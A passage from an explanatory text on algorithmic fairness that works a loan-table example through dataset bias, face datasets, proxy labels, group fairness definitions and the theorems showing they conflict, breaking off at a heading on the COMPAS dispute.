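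*DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes representational bias, which concerns how many people from each group are in a dataset, from stereotypical bias, which is a correlation between group and label. One measure of representation is the "effective number" of groups, e raised to the power of −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share. It is 2 for the loan table, where the groups are equal in size, and 1.38 for a dataset split 90 to 10. The paper measures stereotypical bias with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no correlation) to 1. In the loan table it is 0.30, because 60% of Group A repaid and 30% of Group B did. Adding more borrowers in the same proportions would not change it. The name "stereotypical" better suits the paper's own example of photographs used to train software to read facial expressions, where women are often overrepresented among the happy faces and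 underrepresented among the angry ones.

### Face datasets from Gender Shades to FHIBE

The best-known study of missing groups, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined two collections of faces that developers used to test face software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. In 2017 they used these photographs to test three companies' software for classifying faces as male or female. The table gives the percentage of faces each company's software misclassified.

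| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but the figures for the groups add up to the figures for everyone only if they are shares of each group's faces.)

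Photographs from different parliaments differed in quality, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only South African members, whose photographs were consistent. Error rates were still highest for darker-skinned women, and all the errors made by Microsoft's classifier were on photographs of them.

The older test collections would hardly have revealed the problem. If software gets 34.7% of darker women wrong, this adds 1.5 percentage points to its overall error on IJB-A, and 7.4 points on the parliamentary photographs. Suresh and Guttag call this flaw in the test data evaluation bias. They think the training data probably also had too few darker women, but the companies had not said what data they used. The two faults need separate fixes, since a better test can show that a model is weak but does not improve it. The study led developers to test on more balanced collections.

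Many of these collections also used pictures of people without asking them. In November 2025 a team at Sony AI published FHIBE, a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared it with 27 earlier datasets that researchers had used to check fairness. Most of the earlier datasets used images copied from the internet, seven had been withdrawn by their makers, and only four included any mention of consent. The people in FHIBE agreed in writing to this use of their pictures and described their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, which for the median participant was 12 times the applicable minimum wage.

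In FHIBE, 44.7% of the images come from Africa, 6.0% from North America and 4.4% from Europe. FHIBE does not represent the world's population, since fewer than a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Its imbalance is the opposite of that in COCO, an older and widely used collection in which 48.3% of the images are North American, so FHIBE comes closest to the normic ideal. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to confirm some known biases and find new ones, including worse performance on older people.

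Better data of this kind has limits. FHIBE divides people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone into 1,234 combinations. The median combination has nine images, so one mistake changes that combination's error rate by 11 percentage points. According to Nature Asia, the dataset's makers acknowledge that it was difficult and expensive to create. They designed it for testing models, and it has fewer than a hundredth as many images as ImageNet, so it can't replace the large collections developers use for training.

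### Labels that stand in for something else

A label is often a proxy, something recorded in place of what people want to know. For example, universities that want to predict success record grades instead. Measurement bias arises when the proxy leaves out too much of what it stands for, or when it works differently for different groups. If a factory monitors one site more closely than another, it will record more errors there even if the workers at both sites perform equally well.

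*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by illness rather than predicted cost would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

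The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so auditors who checked its predictions only against costs would have found little wrong. More records of Black patients would not have helped either, since their costs would have been just as misleading. The researchers and the software's maker developed a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the researchers' measure of the bias by 84%.

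Wrong labels also affect every later measurement of fairness. Suppose the branches that serve Group B write off a loan after one missed payment, while Group A's branches wait three months. Of the 70 recorded defaulters in Group B, 10 would have repaid if the lender had waited. The model approved 8 of these 10 and refused 2. Here are the rates before and after correcting the labels.

| Rate | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, corrected |
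|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30 of 100 = 30% | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38 of 100 = 38% | 38 of 100 = 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 24 of 30 = 80% | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 14 of 70 = 20% | 6 of 60 = 10% |
| Precision | 85.7% | 24 of 38 = 63.2% | 32 of 38 = 84.2% |

The model and its decisions haven't changed, but comparing Group B with Group A now gives different results. The auditor, who thought the model too generous to Group B, now finds almost no gap in precision. The developer can still say that borrowers who repay have the same chance of getting a loan in both groups, but a defaulter in Group B is now only half as likely to get one as a defaulter in Group A. The applicant from Group B, who compared selection rates, sees no change because those rates don't depend on the labels. With a profit of $300 on each repaid loan and a loss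 of $700 on each default, the lender's loss of $2,600 on Group B becomes a profit of $5,400.

The true positive rate stays at 80% only because the model approved 8 of the 10 mislabelled people, the same proportion as among the other borrowers who repaid. If it had approved 2 and refused 8, the corrected true positive rate would be 65%, the false positive rate would still be 20%, and precision would be 68.4%. Fawkes and colleagues prove that when the only errors are repayments recorded as defaults, the recorded true positive rate is correct as long as the model is as likely to approve a mislabelled repayer as any other repayer in the same group. This condition will often fail. For example, a branch might be quickest to write off borrowers with small savings, and a model that uses savings would also refuse more of them.

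To fix this, the lender has to apply the same rule for defaults in all its branches and recheck the old cases. Collecting more records from the same branches would only make the lender more confident in the wrong base rate.

### Annotators' judgments

Many labels record someone's opinion, for example on whether a message is offensive. Suresh and Guttag treat annotators' prejudices as measurement bias, because annotation is a way of measuring. Zhang and colleagues mention a widely used collection of tweets in which paid annotators marked tweets in African American English as offensive nearly twice as often as tweets with a similar meaning in standard American English. Models trained on those labels reproduce this bias.

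Zhang and colleagues define annotation bias as giving different labels to content that means the same but refers to different groups. To estimate it, they take the average label for each group and report the largest difference between any two averages. This measures annotation bias only if the groups' items are otherwise alike. In the loan table, the average label is 0.6 for Group A and 0.3 for Group B, so the estimated bias is 0.3, even if every label is correct and no annotator was involved. A fairer check would give annotators pairs of texts that differ only in dialect or in the group they mention.

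One remedy is to choose annotators who understand the material. Suresh and Guttag describe a project in which researchers studied tweets by young people involved in Chicago gangs and hired people from the community to interpret them. Some words that looked like threats were lyrics by a local rapper. Additional annotators without this knowledge would probably have agreed on the wrong interpretation.

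### One model for unlike groups

A dataset can be accurate and balanced and still produce a poor model if the same feature means different things in different groups. Suppose that people in Group A usually move house because they have lost a job, and people in Group B because they have found one. Among those who moved in the past year, 40% of Group A and 80% of Group B repaid their loans. Among those who didn't move, 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B did. If these four sets of borrowers are the same size, the overall repayment rate is 60% for both movers and non-movers. A model trained without information about group membership would therefore treat moving as irrelevant, although it helps predict repayment within each group.

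Aggregation bias arises when a single model is used for groups that differ in ways that matter to the prediction. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measurement that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels seem to differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so a single model for predicting complications may not work well for any group. An analyst can check for this bias by fitting a separate model for each group and comparing the models.

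When a feature means different things in two groups, adding rows or improving labels does not help. The developer has to let the model treat the groups differently or find features that mean the same in both. The first option conflicts with the common advice to hide protected attributes from a model and is illegal for some decisions.

### Datasets that a program can tell apart

Researchers who work on images also use "dataset bias" in a sense that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a program to identify which of 12 collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Each collection reflected its makers' habits. For instance, one showed cars mostly from the side, and another contained a disproportionate number of racing cars. Models trained on one collection tended to do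 worse on the others.

Makers of later datasets tried to gather more varied images, but the problem remained. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern neural network to identify which of three very large internet datasets an image came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

This result doesn't show that anyone is worse off. A program could probably tell two branches' loan records apart by how the clerks wrote dates, which harms nobody. The test can also miss serious faults. If three collections all leave out the same people, a program can't use that absence to tell the collections apart. The usual precaution against this kind of bias is to test a model on data from a different source, but this reveals an unfair gap only if the new source includes the missing people.

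### Faults in the standard test datasets

Researchers usually use public datasets to test new methods for making models fairer. Between 2014 and mid-2021 they used more than 200 datasets, but three were far more popular than most. Adult appeared in 118 papers, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

The Adult dataset comes from an American population survey of March 1994, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Few real decisions depend on this prediction. The results are sensitive to the $50,000 threshold, people tend to understate their income in such surveys, and about 7% of the rows have missing values. German Credit describes real loans, but they were made half a century ago, and the data covers only people whom the bank had accepted. It also has the mixed-up column for sex, and its older version reverses the codes for "foreign worker", so fewer than 5% of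 the borrowers appear to be German.

The COMPAS dataset holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS risk score in 2013 or 2014. Journalists assembled it from several public sources, matching people by name and date of birth, and some matches are wrong. Its label records whether police arrested someone again. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, so a model that looks equally accurate for two races in these records may not be equally accurate at predicting who commits crimes. Datasets like COMPAS remain popular because they describe real people, list protected attributes and have base rates that differ between groups, and because earlier papers used them.

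Fawkes and colleagues checked the standard datasets for three problems: a label that is only a proxy, a sample that leaves out part of the population, and outcomes that depend on the decision maker's other policies. They report that all 14 datasets they examined had at least one problem and that 60% had all three. However, their detailed list assesses 12 datasets, 8 of which have all three problems, and leaves out Adult because its task is artificial. Some of the assessments are also debatable. For instance, they find no proxy problem in German Credit, although its label depends on what the bank counted as keeping to the contract. Still, few of the datasets would be free of all three problems even under a more lenient assessment.

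They then used sensitivity analysis to calculate how much such faults could matter. In this method, an analyst assumes that at most a certain share of the records is wrong and works out the best and worst values that a fairness measure could have. In the loan table, suppose that up to 10 of Group B's 100 labels are wrong, in either direction, and nobody knows which. Group B's selection rate is still 38%, but its false positive rate could be anywhere from 6.7% to 30%, its true positive rate from 60% to 100%, and its precision from 36.8% to 89.5%.

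Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 models on each dataset and found much the same order. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust, and comparisons of precision were the most fragile. In one test on Adult, they assumed that up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing. Under those assumptions, a model trained to have equal error rates could, in the worst case, be as unequal as the measure allows.

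These figures are limits, and the true values may be much less extreme. To narrow the limits, an analyst needs to know how people made the records. If the lender knows that its branches sometimes recorded repayments as defaults but never recorded defaults as repayments, Group B's precision must lie between 63.2% and 89.5%.

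## Fairness as equal rates between groups

Even with perfect labels, the three people who disagreed about the loan table would still disagree, because they compared different rates. Researchers have turned each comparison into a definition of fairness. The applicant compared selection rates (demographic parity), the developer compared true positive rates (equal opportunity), and the auditor compared precision (predictive parity).

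*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) follows a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in sorting such definitions into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. The families differ in which quantities must be statistically independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so Ŷ ⊥ G | Y means that among people with the same label (Y), knowing someone's group (G) doesn't help to guess the decision (Ŷ).

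| Definition | Family and statement | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Independence: Ŷ ⊥ G | 56% approved | 38% approved | No |
| Equalized odds | Separation: Ŷ ⊥ G given Y | 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters approved | 80% and 20% | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | Part of separation: Ŷ ⊥ G given Y = 1 | 80% of repayers approved | 80% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Part of sufficiency: Y ⊥ G given Ŷ = 1 | 85.7% of approved people repaid | 63.2% | No |

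As long as the groups' base rates differ, no adjustment to this model would make every entry in the last column "yes" without making its decisions useless. The proof is in the next section.

### Equal selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). Supporters argue on moral grounds that belonging to a protected group should not affect a person's chances. If the groups now repay at different rates because of past exclusion, they don't want the lender's approval rates to reflect that difference.

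The formula contains no Y, so it doesn't depend on the labels. Grazioso and colleagues therefore recommend it where labels are missing or unreliable, as with the prejudiced ratings of laboratory technicians. They call it "non-conservative" because meeting it usually means changing the existing pattern of outcomes. Even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail to meet demographic parity, since it would approve 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B. Demographic parity is also poorly suited to diagnosis, because doctors don't want a test to find a disease equally often in men and women if it is more common in men.

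Hardt and colleagues object that a lender can meet the definition by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other. Suppose the lender keeps its model for Group A and picks 56 people from Group B by lottery. Selection rates are now equal, but only about 17 of the 56 will repay. Someone in Group B who would repay has a 56% chance of a loan, down from 80% under the original model. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on one group and its model predicts repayment poorly for that group. The lender could also reach parity by turning away 18 more people in Group A, which would help nobody in Group B.

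Conditional statistical parity requires equal selection rates only among people who are alike in some feature that the lender may legitimately consider. It is written Ŷ ⊥ G | L, where L is that feature. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in Group A and 40 of the 100 in Group B have substantial savings. The lender approves 65% of the people with savings in each group (52 and 26) and 20% of those without (4 and 12). The totals are still 56 and 38, so demographic parity fails, but conditional statistical parity holds.

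Supporters see this as fair because the lender treats people with the same savings alike. The definition suits decisions where everyone accepts the feature as a good reason for different treatment. Like demographic parity, it uses no labels. The result depends on the choice of feature, and Grazioso and colleagues warn that a feature closely tied to the group can hide a disparity. In the extreme case, the two groups live in different districts and the lender compares people only within districts. The lender could then refuse everyone in Group B and still meet the definition, because no district contains both groups.

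### Equal error rates

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the definition, wanted a test that a perfectly accurate model would always pass. Decision rates may differ between groups, but only because outcome rates differ. Equal opportunity applies the requirement only to people with the favourable label. In lending, for example, people who will repay should have the same chance of getting a loan, whatever their group.

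Hardt and colleagues also argue that their criterion gives lenders a reason to improve their predictions for every group. A lender that only maximises profit may not bother to learn how to recognise good borrowers in a small group, so good borrowers in that group are refused loans. If the lender has to approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, it has to accept more bad loans from the group it predicts poorly. The lender then bears the cost of its poor predictions, which it can reduce by collecting better data.

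These definitions suit cases where the label is reliable and one kind of mistake causes most of the harm. Grazioso and colleagues give the example of a test that detects a serious disease in 90% of sick people in one group and 60% in another. Sick people in the second group are four times as likely to go untreated. For predictions of crime, they suggest equal false positive rates, often called predictive equality, because a false positive can lead to jail for someone who would not have reoffended.

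These definitions all assume that the labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, the measured rates may be wrong too, as in the example of the hasty branches. Even accurate labels can record an injustice, and a model that reproduces it exactly can still meet these definitions of fairness.

A lender can also meet equalized odds by refusing everyone, or by tossing a coin for each applicant. Equal opportunity allows more harm, because it places no limit on loans to people who will default. The lender could still approve 24 of the 30 repayers in Group B and also approve all 70 defaulters. If default ruins a borrower's credit record, the lender would harm 70 people in Group B compared with 8 in Group A, even though the true positive rate is still 80% in both groups.

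Hardt and colleagues calculated what each definition would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months, and assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower's chance of not defaulting was above 82%.

| Lender's policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each racial group | 100% |
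| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black people who would not default found it much harder to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. Equalized odds was expensive for the lender, which had to predict as badly for every group as it did for the group it predicted worst, partly by deciding at random for people with middling scores. This made loans slightly harder to get for people of all races who would not default. The exact percentages matter less than their order because Hardt and colleagues chose a broad measure of default to make the differences easy to see. The risk of default on a single new loan was much lower, at about 2%.

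### Equal reliability

Predictive parity requires approved people in each group to be equally likely to repay, which reflects the decision maker's point of view. Grazioso and colleagues imagine a program that invites people to job interviews. If 80% of the people it invites from one group could do the job but only 50% from another, recruiters will learn to take the second group's invitations less seriously, which will hurt good candidates from that group. The definition suits tools whose users act on a prediction without being able to check it, such as software that advises doctors.

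The full sufficiency condition, Y ⊥ G | Ŷ, also applies to refusals. In the loan table, 12 of the 44 people refused in Group A would have repaid (27.3%), compared with 6 of 62 in Group B (9.7%), so the model fails the condition for refusals too.

Like equalized odds, predictive parity relies on correct labels, but only for people who were approved. It does not limit how many creditworthy applicants the lender can turn away. Suppose the lender approves only seven people from Group B, and six of them repay. Precision is 6/7, or 85.7%, the same as in Group A. The lender meets predictive parity even though it refuses 24 of the 30 people in Group B who would have repaid.

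Calibration applies the idea of equal rates to scores. A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 75 of every 100 people who score 0.75 repay their loans. As a fairness definition, calibration requires that people with the same score (R) have the same chance of repayment (Y) in every group (G), written Y ⊥ G | R.

A calibrated score does not guarantee predictive parity once the lender sets a threshold, as Hardt and colleagues note. Suppose the lender approves 50 people from each group, and every approved person scores either 0.9 or 0.7. If 40 of the 50 in Group A score 0.9, then 43 will repay. If only 10 of the 50 in Group B score 0.9, then 37 will repay. The score is calibrated in both groups, but precision is 86% in Group A and 74% in Group B.

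Calibrated scores can also be very crude. A lender could ignore every feature except group membership and give everyone in Group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in Group B a score of 0.3. Both scores match the groups' base rates, so they are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve all of Group A and none of Group B. Hardt and colleagues say that calibration across groups indicates that the score has captured all the predictive value of the protected attribute, which is different from protecting people against its use.

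### Different reasons behind the same rates

All the definitions in the opening table use only three facts about each person: the group, the label and the decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that these facts are not enough to distinguish some cases that most people would judge differently.

Hardt and colleagues constructed two lending cases with identical statistics of group, label and score. In the first, a lender's score combines applicants' financial records with something that merely reveals their group, such as the language they speak at home. Including this information makes the score more accurate, because the groups repay at different rates, but it looks like profiling. In the second, the score is simply the applicant's wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. Both scores fail equalized odds and satisfy calibration, and no other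 test that uses only these statistics could tell the cases apart. An auditor would need to know what the features mean and what causes what.

### Which groups, and how large a gap

Turning a definition into a number requires several more decisions, including how to divide people into groups. Suppose Group B consists of two communities of 50 people each, and the lender approves 28 people from one (56%) and 10 from the other (20%). The combined approval rate is 38%, which is far from the rate for either community. Researchers often merge groups in this way. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of methods for making models fairer, gives the example of the COMPAS data, whose six racial categories become "Caucasian" and "not Caucasian". *Fairmetrics* (2025) describes a software package for measuring fairness that compares only two groups, partly because researchers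 have not agreed on how to handle more.

Grazioso and colleagues compare every pair of groups and report the largest gap. Other researchers compare each group with the overall average, which can give a different result. The lender approved 94 of 200 people, or 47%. Group A's approval rate is 9 points above that and Group B's is 9 points below, so with a limit of 10 points the lender would pass the second test but fail the first, because the groups are 18 points apart.

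Decisions can also have more than two outcomes. A lender that approves half of each group meets demographic parity even if it gives Group A cheap loans and Group B expensive ones. Grazioso and colleagues would compare the groups' shares of each type of loan.

Researchers can compare groups' selection rates by their difference or their ratio, and the two methods can lead to different conclusions. Luo and colleagues describe a common convention for each. The first allows the rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The second, which comes from American employment law, requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher.

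| Selection rates | Gap | Within 10 points? | Ratio | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% and 38% | 18 points | No | 0.68 | No |
| 5.6% and 3.8% | 1.8 points | Yes | 0.68 | No |
| 95% and 80% | 15 points | No | 0.84 | Yes |

The ratio between two groups also changes if we compare refusal rates instead of approval rates. In the last row, the lender refuses 5% of one group and 20% of the other, a rate four times as high.

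Both conventions ignore the number of people involved. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed limits raise false alarms about small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a lender tossed a coin to decide applications from ten people in each group, the approval rates would differ by more than 10 points about half the time. With 100,000 people in each group, chance could not plausibly explain a 9-point gap, which would mean 9,000 fewer approvals for one group but would still pass a 10-point limit. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adjusts for group size and shows when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

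The loan table is a small sample. If its 200 people represent a much larger number of applicants, the usual 95% interval for the gap in selection rates runs from about 4 to 32 points. Retraining the model on slightly different data would add more uncertainty. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, estimate this added uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, training a model on each, and checking how much the measured unfairness varies. In their method, the user has to supply the tolerated level of unfairness, r. A lender can use statistics to work out how sure to be that its gap is below 10 points, but it still has to decide whether a 10-point gap is acceptable.

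### Combinations of attributes

A lender can approve men and women at the same rate, and Black and white people at the same rate, and still treat Black women badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that approves all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. With 100 applicants in each of the four groups, the model approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black applicants and half of the white applicants, but it rejects all 100 Black women and all 100 white men.

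| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find perfect demographic parity for both. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the drawing of electoral districts to fix a result. It need not be deliberate, and they found milder cases when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later study by Kearns's team found that common techniques for making models fairer often equalised rates for each attribute on its own but left substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

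Their remedy, subgroup fairness, checks a very large number of groups defined by combinations of protected attributes. For each subgroup, the auditor multiplies its share of the population, α, by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, β. The model passes if this product is no more than a chosen tolerance, γ, for every subgroup. Black women in the table are a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Kearns and colleagues define a version for false positive rates in the same way. They call equal false positive rates "equal opportunity", which is confusing because Hardt and colleagues gave that name to equal true positive rates. Other researchers have extended calibration to many subgroups and call this "multicalibration".

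Multiplying by α makes the test less strict about unequal treatment of small groups. If a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of them, the product is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which passes with a tolerance of 0.01. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. Some limit on which groups are protected is unavoidable, since any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the "group" of people it gets wrong. Grazioso and colleagues instead treat each combination as a full group and report the largest gap, so a small group counts as much as a large one, but chance affects the result more.

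The number of combinations is also a practical problem, since 18 yes-or-no attributes produce 262,144 of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair subgroup is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone. A rule that predicts those decisions well picks out people whom the model treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find such a rule, but ordinary learning methods often do. Kearns and colleagues used these methods to build a system in which one program trains a model, another searches for the subgroup the model treats most unequally, and the first adjusts the model in response. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the system brought false positive rates close together across the subgroups and still produced a useful model.

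### How many metrics there are, and which ones people use

Each combination of these choices can become a metric with its own name. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* counted 109 metrics, some of them based on similarity between individuals or on causes, in 324 papers that reported experiments. Luo and colleagues put the number in wide use at a little over 20. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) also counted metrics in 95 software engineering studies.

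| Metric | *Bias Mitigation* (324 papers) | *Systematic Mapping* (95 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 136 | 25 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 60 | 13 |
| Gap in true positive rates (equal opportunity) | 91 | 24 |
| Equalized odds | 51 | not listed |
| Average odds difference | not listed | 26 |

Demographic parity, as a gap or a ratio, and equal opportunity are among the most used metrics in both counts, but predictive parity is not in either. The average odds difference, which leads the software count, is the average of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. In its basic form, the two gaps can cancel out. If a model approved 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in Group A, but 60% and 40% in Group B, the gaps would be −20 and +20 points and the average would be zero. The model would look perfectly fair by this measure, although it was much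 worse at telling repayers from defaulters in Group B.

Using several metrics can guard against such accidents, but 45% of the papers in the *Bias Mitigation* survey used only one. Luo and colleagues report that experts tend to pick popular metrics that are easy to apply, or reuse whatever their organisation used last time. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) offers a flowchart for matching the metric to the situation, based on twelve criteria that include known biases in the data.

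*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that some teams applied demographic parity or equalized odds, but several used no fairness metric and inferred fairness from general measures such as accuracy. Accuracy can hide even larger differences between groups than it did in the loan table. Grazioso and colleagues imagine two men and two women who apply for a loan, which only one man and one woman would repay. A lender that approves both men and refuses both women is 50% accurate for each sex.

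## Why the equal-rate definitions conflict

No useful model can satisfy the applicant, the developer and the auditor at once, because 60% of Group A repay their loans but only 30% of Group B do.

### Selection rates against error rates

Everyone who gets a loan either repays it or defaults. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

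The selection rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 in Group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 in Group B. The error rates are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from the base rates. When equalized odds holds, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which in the loan table is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so it is no better than chance at telling them apart.

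In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove this result and illustrate it with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Among the applicants, a third of experienced workers repay on time, but only a tenth of young workers do. The bank satisfies equalized odds if it preselects 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, but it then preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It could instead satisfy demographic parity by preselecting 30% of each group, still including 70% of the repayers in each, but it would then wrongly preselect 26% of the young defaulters and only 10% of the experienced ones. Demographic parity is therefore compatible with equal opportunity, which compares only repayers, and conflicts only with full equalized odds.

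This conflict gets worse as a model becomes more accurate, because the gap in selection rates rises towards the full gap in base rates as TPR − FPR rises towards 1. Bargh and colleagues suggest addressing the social causes of the difference in base rates, since only random selection would remove the conflict within the model.

Bargh and colleagues also warn auditors who lack labels and so check only demographic parity, as the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends for some risk profiling. These auditors may find a gap in selection rates where the error rates are equal, or no gap where the error rates are very unequal. Bargh and colleagues advise finding out whether the base rates differ before relying on the check.

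### Precision against error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the auditor's rate to the developer's with a second formula:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

The middle fraction is the number of mistaken approvals for each correct one. In Group A it is 8/48, so the formula gives 0.6/0.4 × 8/48 × 0.8 = 0.2. In Group B it is 14/24, so the formula gives 0.3/0.7 × 14/24 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both results match the loan table.

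Now suppose the auditor insists that precision in Group B rise to Group A's 85.7%, and the developer insists that the lender keep approving 80% of repayers. Group B still has 24 correct approvals, so it can have only 4 mistaken ones. Its false positive rate falls to 4/70, or 5.7%, against 20% in Group A. A defaulter in Group A is now 3.5 times as likely to get a loan as a defaulter in Group B. This factor comes from the base rates, since the odds of repayment are 3.5 times as high in Group A (60 to 40) as in Group B (30 to 70).

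The table compares the original decisions with three alternatives for the same 200 people. Each cell gives the rate for Group A and then for Group B.

| What the lender equalises | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates (original) | 56%, 38% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 85.7%, 63.2% |
| Precision and true positive rate | 56%, 28% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5.7% | 85.7%, 85.7% |
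| Precision and selection rate | 28%, 28% | 40%, 80% | 10%, 5.7% | 85.7%, 85.7% |
| Selection rate and true positive rate | 56%, 56% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 45.7% | 85.7%, 42.9% |

In every row, two rates are equal across the groups. To equalise three, the lender would have to avoid every defaulter or make useless decisions. The second row would also be hard to achieve in practice, because removing ten mistaken approvals from Group B while keeping all the correct ones takes better information about Group B, not just a higher threshold.

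### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for defaulters in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

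The proof needs only two equations. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who repay, which is 60 in Group A and 30 in Group B. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers, the same in both groups. Then

40x + 60y = 60 and 70x + 30y = 30.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means a score of 0 for every defaulter and 1 for every repayer. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions, the simplest of which is to give everyone the base rate as a score. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it also applies to a loan officer's guesses.

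The theorem is about average scores, though people often cite it as if it were about decisions. A calibrated score can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. Suppose the lender scores each applicant by the repayment rate among people in the same group who received the same decision. In Group A, approved applicants score 0.857 and refused applicants score 0.273. In Group B, the scores are 0.632 and 0.097. These scores are calibrated, and approving everyone who scores above 0.5 reproduces the original loan table, with its equal error rates. Repayers still have different average scores (0.74 in Group A and 0.52 in Group B), as the theorem requires. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar, whose work Bargh and colleagues cite, have studied how to reconcile calibration with equal error rates. Their approach weakens the conflict for someone who cares about calibrated scores and fair decisions,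 but it doesn't help the auditor, because precision is still 85.7% in Group A and 63.2% in Group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

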